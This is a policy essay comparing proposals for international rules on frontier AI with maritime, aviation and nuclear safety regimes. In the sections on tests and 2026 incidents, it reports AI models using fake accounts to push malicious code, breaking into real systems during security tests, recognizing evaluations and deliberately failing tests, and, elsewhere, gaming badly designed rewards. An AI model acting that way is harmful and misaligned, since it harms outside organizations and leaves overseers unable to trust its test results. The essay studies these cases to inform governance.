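| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards body takes part | National standards body takes part |
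| EU Code of Practice | Most leading developers signed; Meta refused | No company on the first list |

The United States has also signed the Council of Europe's convention without ratifying it. Its current government is sceptical of international rules for AI. It objected to the UN panel and voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. At a summit in India the same month, the head of the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, but the United States did not sign.

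The United States does sign AI declarations of its own making. In June 2026 it joined 34 other countries in a pro-growth statement on AI opportunity, according to Tanner and colleagues. In November it signed a declaration with nine others that calls protecting AI supply chains a "shared endeavour", as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports. Both concern trade, investment and supply security more than model safety.

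China has put its effort into an organization that it hosts. The US and Chinese governments both take part in the UN bodies and in ISO/IEC's committee, which can advise them but cannot bind them. American and Chinese developers are subject to the EU's binding rules when they sell there, but neither government currently has an international duty to have frontier models tested or to report the results.

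## How frontier AI differs from ships, aircraft and reactors

Critics of comparing AI with older safety regimes have focused on nuclear energy, because proposals for an "IAEA for AI" depend on that comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI and collects the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while people use AI throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than an enrichment plant, and private companies do much of the AI research. Experts also disagree about how serious AI's risks are and how fast it will develop.

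Hatz accepts these differences but defends the nuclear comparison, because many of its uses do not require AI to resemble uranium. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. This defence is sound, but lessons about what to avoid do not establish whether nuclear-style inspections would work on AI.

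Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which examines bodies such as ICAO and the IAEA, suggests asking which of their functions AI needs rather than which institution is the closest analogy. Each function depends on particular conditions, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

### Speed

A SOLAS amendment usually needs 18 to 24 months to take effect, and IMO plans five and a half years between the voluntary and binding codes for autonomous ships. AI models change much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

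Eighteen months is five doublings, so the horizon would grow 32-fold before an amendment took effect, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of one person's full-time work.

| Wait | Example | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Shortest wait for an aviation standard after adoption | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 18 months | Fast SOLAS amendment | 32 times | 6 times |
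| 24 months | Slower SOLAS amendment | about 100 times | 11 times |
| 5½ years | Autonomous ships, voluntary code to binding code | about 330,000 times | about 690 times |

The figure of 330,000 would mean tasks that take one person more than 4,000 years. It is not a reliable forecast, because no one can extrapolate a trend that far.

Time horizons are a rough measure. METR (2026) warned in January that a time horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The tasks are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues, based partly on data from inside OpenAI, that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

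OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. This is far below what a 27-hour horizon suggests, but in October the agents also completed 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, better than their March rate on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is why the table includes a slower column. Growth may be slower still for work that has to be reliable. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much less from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

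Even at the slower pace, models would handle tasks six times as long by the time an amendment adopted today took effect. Rules that prescribe test questions would become outdated much faster than a duty to report the theft of model weights, which means the same whatever the model can do. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on the model's abilities. A treaty that prescribed those problems would have needed an amendment within months.

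### What counts as a frontier model

Surveyors can measure a ship's tonnage, and reactors are easy to recognize, but it is harder to say which AI models a safety rule should cover. Regulators have mostly used the amount of computation used in training (training compute), as the EU's AI Act does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that dangerous capabilities would be a more direct criterion, but developers often discover those only after training or release. They can estimate compute in advance. By 2024 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny, though the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

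Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend largely on more compute, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. There is now evidence that they have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed models it was meant to catch. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, which suggests that a regulator would need the developer's own records.

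OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November 2026: pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He suggested that companies agree not to go below certain loss levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that the next stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

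| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing the intended task.

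Loss is also hard to compare between companies. It varies with the training data and with how each developer's software splits text into pieces, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It can still show a trend within one company. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

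Shipping has similar trouble with thresholds. Owners have long ordered "paragraph ships", designed to fall just under a tonnage limit, but the rules have survived. A threshold only has to identify which models a regulator should examine, not measure how dangerous they are. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to matter, so a low threshold would add little burden for now, although it would cover more companies as computing became cheaper. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. That would miss fewer dangerous models but require far more judgement than measuring a ship.

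### Which country would be the flag state

A ship has only one flag state, but several countries could claim authority over an AI model. Suppose a company based in California trains a model in data centres in Texas and Norway, and hospitals in Brazil use it. The United States could claim authority as the company's home and a place of training, Norway as a place of training, and Brazil as the place of use. Microsoft adds that someone in another country could misuse the model to cause harm in yet another.

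Training is easy to locate because data centres are large and visible, but a developer can split the work between sites and send the finished model anywhere. The company's home is the closest equivalent to a flag. It gives one government authority even over models used only inside the company, though a company might change its legal seat, as a shipowner can choose an open registry. The place of use, on which the EU's AI Act relies, corresponds to the port, but Brazil would learn little about a model that the company never sold there. Belfield would let a government regulate both training on its territory and companies based there, which would leave few gaps but could subject one model to two sets of rules.

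Developers would find it harder than shipowners to move to a country with lax rules. A ship can change its flag largely through paperwork, while a frontier developer needs electricity, specialist staff and huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore refuse chips to countries that did not regulate their developers. That threat would be weaker if developers could build frontier models with less compute than Belfield expected, because more countries could then host them.

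Chips would also be easier for inspectors to track than models. An IAEA inspector can find that uranium is missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. A Dutch inspector can detain an unsafe ship in Rotterdam, but governments cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Rules for these models have to apply before publication, while the developer still controls every copy, and only governments with authority over the developer can enforce them then. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, several of which publish their weights, are six to seven months behind American ones. If China stayed outside a treaty, people might be able to download a model with a dangerous capability about half a year after American developers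 had put that capability behind safeguards.

### A few developers in two rival states

Nearly 200 states belong to ICAO, and each gains when another adopts the common rules, because its own passengers and aircraft go there. An aviation convention with only two members would therefore be of little use. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. According to the UN panel, about 90 per cent of the largest supercomputers' computing power is in the United States and China, so a treaty between those two states could cover most frontier training.

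Near-universal membership therefore matters less for controlling how companies develop models. It would matter more for reporting incidents, since a model can cause harm anywhere, and for preventing developers from moving to countries outside the agreement. Leaving most countries out would also invite a complaint already made about the nuclear regime, that a club of advanced states makes rules that keep the others behind.

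Aviation rules still work if a few small countries ignore them, but a treaty on frontier AI could hardly work without both the United States and China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If nobody can define a sufficient lead, the United States could postpone restraint indefinitely.

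ChinaTalk's article disputes the idea that American restraint would give China the lead. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would have less recent work to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But limits on development, such as a cap on compute, would shrink the American lead. On this account, the United States could regulate alone to some extent. The estimates depend on guesses about what Chinese companies would do without American models, which nobody has observed.

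The Cold War shows that rivals can agree on binding rules. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They see no similar understanding about AI yet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also mainly restricted countries other than the superpowers, while a treaty on frontier developers would restrict the two rivals themselves. The US–Soviet treaty on missile defences is a closer precedent, but missile programmes were visible from outside, whereas outsiders can see a data centre but not what it is training.

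### Tests without an accident record

Governments wrote the first SOLAS convention two years after the *Titanic* sank, and regulators have since learned from many wrecks and air crashes. AI has no comparable record of disasters, so safety rules would have to rely mainly on tests, and the tests are immature. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 can complete ran from 5 to 66 hours. An aviation authority would not certify an aircraft with that much uncertainty about its range.

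Unlike a lifeboat winch, a model may also recognize that someone is testing it. In one evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement reflects better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If awareness explains it, a regulator could pass a model that would behave worse in use.

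Outside testers also have a weaker position than ship surveyors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, in which the company decides how much access to give, with the independence of bank examiners.

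Nuclear regulation partly shows how to regulate AI without past accidents to learn from. Regulators can license reactors of new designs before any has failed, because the operator must present a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests that AI developers present safety cases before large training runs. But engineers can calculate how a reactor core will heat up if its cooling fails, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a new model will behave.

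### Cross-border incidents in 2026

AI developers began to build up a record of incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

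The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking login credentials and several hundred lines of data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned around 9,000 real targets before stopping on its own.

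The tests involved organizations in several countries. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the Israeli firm Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The fake accounts appeared in a British government test of an American model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

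Anthropic says it notified all the parties affected by its four cases. No AI treaty in force required any government to warn another, as the 1986 convention on early notification does for nuclear accidents. Domestic law still applies. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint. But a victim may not know that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was.

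An AI notification treaty would also need to require developers to look for incidents. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident within two days. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while collecting test records to share with METR. A duty to report "forthwith" would have had no effect in the seven months before the company found it. But disclosure by one company can prompt others to search. Anthropic discovered its first three cases in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

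## Which combination of binding and advisory rules suits frontier AI

Researchers have proposed five main ways to combine binding and advisory rules for frontier AI. They disagree about which rules should be binding, who should check compliance, and how to treat countries that do not join.

| Proposal | What would bind | What would be advisory | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary codes and standards | Nothing internationally | Everything | Companies, private certifiers, AI safety institutes |
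| Framework convention | General duties, then detailed protocols | Whatever is not yet in a protocol | A body that the convention sets up |
| Certification of states | National laws and trade limits | The standards, until states write them into law | An international organization checks governments, which check developers |
| Inspectorate with a chip agreement | Safety checks, as a condition for buying advanced chips | Early standards, before monitoring begins | International inspectors |
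| Conditional treaty | Audits above a threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Methods that the institutes develop | AI safety institutes and accredited private auditors |

### The five proposals

Some researchers would build on existing voluntary codes and technical standards because they think a new treaty is unlikely soon. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarizes their case, the obstacles are rivalry between states, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and slow ratification. Klein and Patrick would therefore let different groups of states join different initiatives, and they hope non-binding agreements will prepare the way for binding ones. Roberts and others would add an expert body to look for shared goals.

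Technical standards would supply much of the detail. Fort (2024) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC works slowly. Committees usually revise a standard every five years, though they can start earlier. Fort wants AI safety institutes to help write the standards because they have technical staff and government backing. A country can make a standard binding at home by referring to it in a law.

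According to Scholefield and colleagues, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention because separate treaties on each AI problem would fragment the law. They worry that a broad convention could stay vague, so they would list the intended protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. Cass-Beggs and others have listed nine possible protocols.

*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a World AI Cooperation Organization in which committees of safety specialists would write standards that take their force from a binding treaty. Eight days before the article was published, 29 states signed an agreement founding an organization of that name, but public descriptions of the agreement mention no such powers.

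The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also most resembles the framework convention. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. Most of the writing group came from Beijing institutions. The report proposes a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would set standards and gradually create duties for states "through instruments such as international conventions". It also calls for joint emergency procedures for halting a model's deployment. It criticizes export controls and rules made by "small cliques", so it conflicts with the two proposals that rely on trade limits.

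In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments, as ICAO audits aviation authorities, and leave each government to license its own developers. Licences might cover models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. Member states would ban products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. They could do this through national trade law, without a treaty.

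The group included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Villalobos and two Microsoft employees, so some of its members have worked on more than one model. They propose certifying governments partly to protect secrets, since an international inspector inside a leading developer might learn methods that a rival state wants. They also doubt that the UN Security Council, which deals with breaches of nuclear safeguards, could respond quickly enough.

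As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues report that annual airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew enormously. This is weak evidence that ICAO made flying safer, because aircraft also improved. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' rules against money laundering and names those with weak ones. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 to 76 per cent between 2012 and 2022, though Trager and colleagues accept that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

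Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor developers and data centres directly. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology, helping members with skills and computing power. A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries to comply, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear safeguards. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed the agency's checks. They would start with a registry of chips, which could work with reports from as few as six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Later, chips might have to respond to coded signals, so that a long delay would reveal that someone had moved them abroad.

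Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers would have to let AI safety institutes test models above a compute threshold during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Because the pause would depend on a judgement about a particular model, governments would not have to agree on warning signs in advance. Accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer used.

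### How they would handle three cases

No government has applied any of the four more demanding proposals to AI, so the results below are reasoned judgements about how each would work.

| Proposal | A developer in a non-member state releases a dangerous model | Test methods prove wrong within a year | The United States or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary codes and standards | Fails: nobody has to act | Partly works: easy to rewrite, also easy to ignore | Survives, but binds nobody |
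| Framework convention | Fails unless a protocol closes markets | Depends on whether the methods are in a protocol | Survives, but may cover little frontier work |
| Certification of states | Partly works: blocks sales, not downloads | Partly works: standards can change faster than laws and certificates | Probably fails without the US; costly without China |
| Inspectorate with a chip agreement | Partly works: can hinder training, cannot recall a model | Partly works: chip checks stay valid | Fails without the US; works among allies without China |
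| Conditional treaty | Fails: an outsider has no duty to pause | Fails until the institutes correct their tests | Fails, as its proposers accept |

### A dangerous release from outside

Suppose a developer in a country that has joined no international AI agreement trains a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, then publishes the weights. None of the proposals could reverse the release, but some might have made it less likely.

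Voluntary codes would depend on the developer's goodwill. A framework convention would have no more effect by default, since a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. Its parties could add a protocol closing their markets to untested models, but the convention would then work much like the certification scheme.

Under that scheme, members would already be refusing the country's AI products and perhaps withholding chips, which gives its government a reason to join. But once it has accepted those losses, it faces no further penalty when one of its developers releases a dangerous model, unless members add one. The trade limits also work better against a company that sells access to its model than against one that gives the model away. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and customs officers could not easily tell which model had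 helped design an imported product.

Belfield's chip agreement acts earlier, by making frontier models difficult to train. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not rely on stockpiling them. But the agreement would give governments and companies a reason to smuggle chips, build their own supply chain and find training methods that need less computing power. Belfield considers present smuggling small and a rival supply chain years away. After he wrote, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained some frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that more efficient training is the most serious of the three problems.

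The conditional treaty could not require an outsider to test its model or to pause. Monitoring chip sales and electricity use might at least warn members that a large training run was under way.

### Tests that prove wrong

Members might agree on a test for biological risk and discover within a year that models recognize it and deliberately do badly. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. That reasoning does not hold if a model can fail on purpose.

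Under voluntary codes, a developer or safety institute could adopt a better test the week it became available, but others could keep using the old one, and a company might still advertise a certificate based on it. An ISO standard could take years to include the better test. Under a framework convention, how quickly the test could change would depend on how the protocol was drafted. Governments would have to amend a protocol that contained the test itself, but if the protocol referred to a separate code, as SOLAS does for dangerous goods, they might be able to update the test in months.

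The certification body could revise its standards quickly, particularly if it had no treaty to amend. But each member would still have to change its own rules, and certificates issued under the old test would remain in place until the next audit. Secrecy could add further delay, since an American developer might know why the test fails but be unwilling to show foreign experts the evidence. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could sometimes accept a state's recommendation without the technical explanation, though they expect such recommendations to carry less weight.

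If tests of models were worthless, inspectors who relied on them would repeat the mistake made in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors correctly verified the declared nuclear material but missed an undeclared weapons programme. A registry would still show where the chips were, which is an advantage of checking hardware as well as behaviour.

The conditional treaty is most exposed to flawed testing, because its main restriction depends on the test. If the test misses a danger, the pause never begins. False alarms would delay developers and frustrate governments. The institutes could correct their methods without amending the treaty, so they could fix a flaw soon after someone noticed it. The proposal refers only generally to the institutes' findings, so it would not settle which finding counted if the American institute cleared a model that the Chinese institute considered unacceptable. Drafters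 would need a voting rule, and each government would want to know whether rivals could use it to stop its leading company.

### The United States or China outside

Based on the UN scientific panel's figures, an agreement without the United States could reach only about a quarter of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers through the countries where they are located, while one without China could reach about 85 per cent.

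Voluntary codes would be least affected, because companies can sign them without their governments, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Paris Call. A framework convention might keep both countries as members by requiring little of them, but either could then decline to join the protocol on testing. Membership would appear universal even though the binding rules did not cover most frontier developers.

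If the United States refused to join a certification scheme, the other members would have to ban products made with American AI, which their own companies use, or drop the import rule. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement compulsory, so that a government could keep its certificate only if it imposed the trade limits. They warn that the departure of one or a few large markets could then set off a series of changes that weakened or ended the scheme. If China stayed out, members would have more control over chips but would have to restrict imports from a major manufacturing country.

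Belfield's plan is lopsided for a different reason. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain, so the United States and its allies could run the chip agreement without China. He thinks this version is more likely, given the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Without American support, the plan would lose the export controls it builds on. Even with that support, the agency could not inspect Chinese developers, and their restricted access to chips would give them more reason to develop substitutes.

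Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would be effective only if both countries joined. If only one did, its institutes would have to decide whether to stop domestic developers while foreign competitors continued, and they would face great pressure to find the risk acceptable. Governments could make the treaty take effect only after both countries had ratified it, much as the 1974 SOLAS convention took effect only after countries with enough of the world's shipping tonnage had joined. This would prevent a one-sided pause but let either country block the treaty.

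### Binding duties with a code that experts revise

The shipping and aviation precedents suggest a mixed design, with a short treaty for the duties that should stay the same as models change. Each party would have to require its frontier developers to test their models, look for serious incidents and report them within a fixed time, and admit independent auditors.

A separate code would contain the technical details, such as which tests to run, which models to cover, what counts as a serious incident and who may conduct audits. The treaty would make the latest version of the code binding, as SOLAS does with the rules on dangerous goods. An expert committee would propose changes, which would take effect by tacit acceptance.

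Suppose a laboratory shows on 1 February that models are evading a test, and the committee adopts a replacement on 1 April. With aviation's minimum wait of three months, the new test would apply from 1 July, five months after the discovery. With an 18-month wait, which is fast for a SOLAS amendment, it would apply from October of the following year, 20 months after the discovery. At the rate METR has estimated, models' time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in five months and 47-fold in 20. Five months is still long enough for several releases, so the treaty could also forbid developers to rely on a test they know has failed.

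A government that did not follow part of the code would have to announce this and say whether its own rule was stricter, equivalent or weaker, as states do when they notify ICAO of differences. It could not depart from the treaty's three duties. Huang admires the aviation rule and says that being visible to other states "generated a compliance culture". But according to ICAO's audits, many states still have no effective system for notifying differences. Notification might work better for AI because few countries host frontier developers. Those countries could be required to report on every item in the code, so that nobody mistook silence for compliance. Notices about the protection of model weights would have to stay confidential.

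This design handles the faulty test better than the others. It does little about the developer in a non-member state, although members would have to warn each other about incidents they detected. If the United States or China stayed out, the testing duty would lose much of its value, but incident reports would still help the remaining members. Governments could attach trade limits to the treaty, but these would bring the same difficulties as the certification and chip schemes.

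### Writing rules too early

The mixed design might write into law an understanding of AI that soon becomes outdated. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Nobody could defend any one of these numbers confidently enough to justify making it hard to change.

Defenders can answer that such numbers belong in the code. Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. This answer works well for numbers but less well for concepts. A treaty that required tests "before release" would miss a model used only inside a company, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. Correcting that phrase would require a treaty amendment that many governments would have to ratify.

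The treaty's institutions could also be hard to change. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and sees this as a reason to build an AI agency gradually. A gradual start leaves room to correct mistakes, but thirteen years would be a very long time in AI.

The precedents do not show when governments should adopt binding rules. The International Maritime Organization has often started with an advisory code, but a duty to report the theft of model weights needs little scientific agreement. Governments could therefore bind themselves to report incidents first and leave the testing duty for a later protocol. Until then, they would have no common testing duty.

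### Duties that nobody can check

A government could sign the treaty and still let its leading developer run poor tests in private. The British AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues list four ways to verify an AI agreement, from least to most feasible: features built into chips, inspections, remote sensing of data centres, and customs and financial records. The most feasible methods reveal much more about where computing power is than about what a model can do.

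The mixed design partly avoids this problem by imposing duties that outsiders can check, such as admitting an auditor or submitting a report on time. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, know which 13 members filed nothing in 2026. But a developer could meet every such duty and still release a dangerous model. Similarly, American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX followed detailed procedures but missed the fault in the aircraft.

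It also matters who does the inspecting. If national regulators inspect developers and an international body examines only the regulators, secrets are safer, but each government vouches for companies that it may want to succeed. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the choice to lift inspections and said that people would have less confidence in a lift that only the building's owner had inspected. International inspectors would be more credible, but it would be harder to get governments and companies to accept them. Belfield recalls that the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

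Trager and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the international organization could monitor developers for any government that asked, while that government kept the power to impose penalties. This would suit small states without expert regulators, but it would not help with the United States and China, which have the experts and the most secrets to protect.

### Rules made by a small club

A treaty among the few states that matter most to AI development would be quicker to write, but other countries might not regard its rules as legitimate. Fort compares three groups that could write standards together.

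| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

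These ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that governments could choose different memberships for different rules. Incident reporting could be open to all countries, while a smaller group of countries that host frontier developers could negotiate the test methods.

That might still cause resentment. The World Internet Conference's report argues that developing countries often carry heavy compliance costs and have little influence on decisions, and it proposes setting duties according to each country's capacity. The mixed design already does some of this, because its most expensive duties apply only where frontier developers work. But countries without such developers would still be affected by tests they had not helped to choose.

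Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA's board, which guarantees seats to the ten states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology and also includes others. An AI body could do the same and review the list as capabilities spread. Leading states might refuse to join without that influence, but guaranteed seats make it harder for outsiders to believe the rules are neutral. Belfield answers a similar complaint about chips by arguing that the United States and its allies already restrict exports, so an agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access. This may persuade a government that can meet the agreement's conditions, but it is less convincing to one that regards the original restrictions as unjust.

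### National control

Governments may object that foreign auditors and an expert committee would be directing an industry they consider vital to their security. The mixed design partly addresses this objection, since national regulators would license the developers, a government could depart from the code by giving notice, and enough objections could stop a change altogether. A state could also leave the treaty, as states can leave SOLAS.

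If governments may lower any test in the code by filing a notice, a rival cannot rely on the code when deciding whether to restrain its own developers. Forbidding such changes gives the United States, whose current government rejects global governance of AI, a stronger reason to stay out. The drafters could allow equivalent tests and forbid weaker ones, but someone would then have to judge whether a test is equivalent.

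Military AI raises the same difficulty. Huang and Trager et al. would exclude it, because governments are more likely to accept rules for civilian systems. Scholefield et al. would ideally cover both civilian and military systems. However, one company can supply the same model to hospitals and to an army, and a government could use an exemption to avoid the rules by calling a training run military. Requiring the usual tests before any civilian use of an exempted model would reduce this problem, but it would not cover a model that only the armed forces used, or the theft of its weights.
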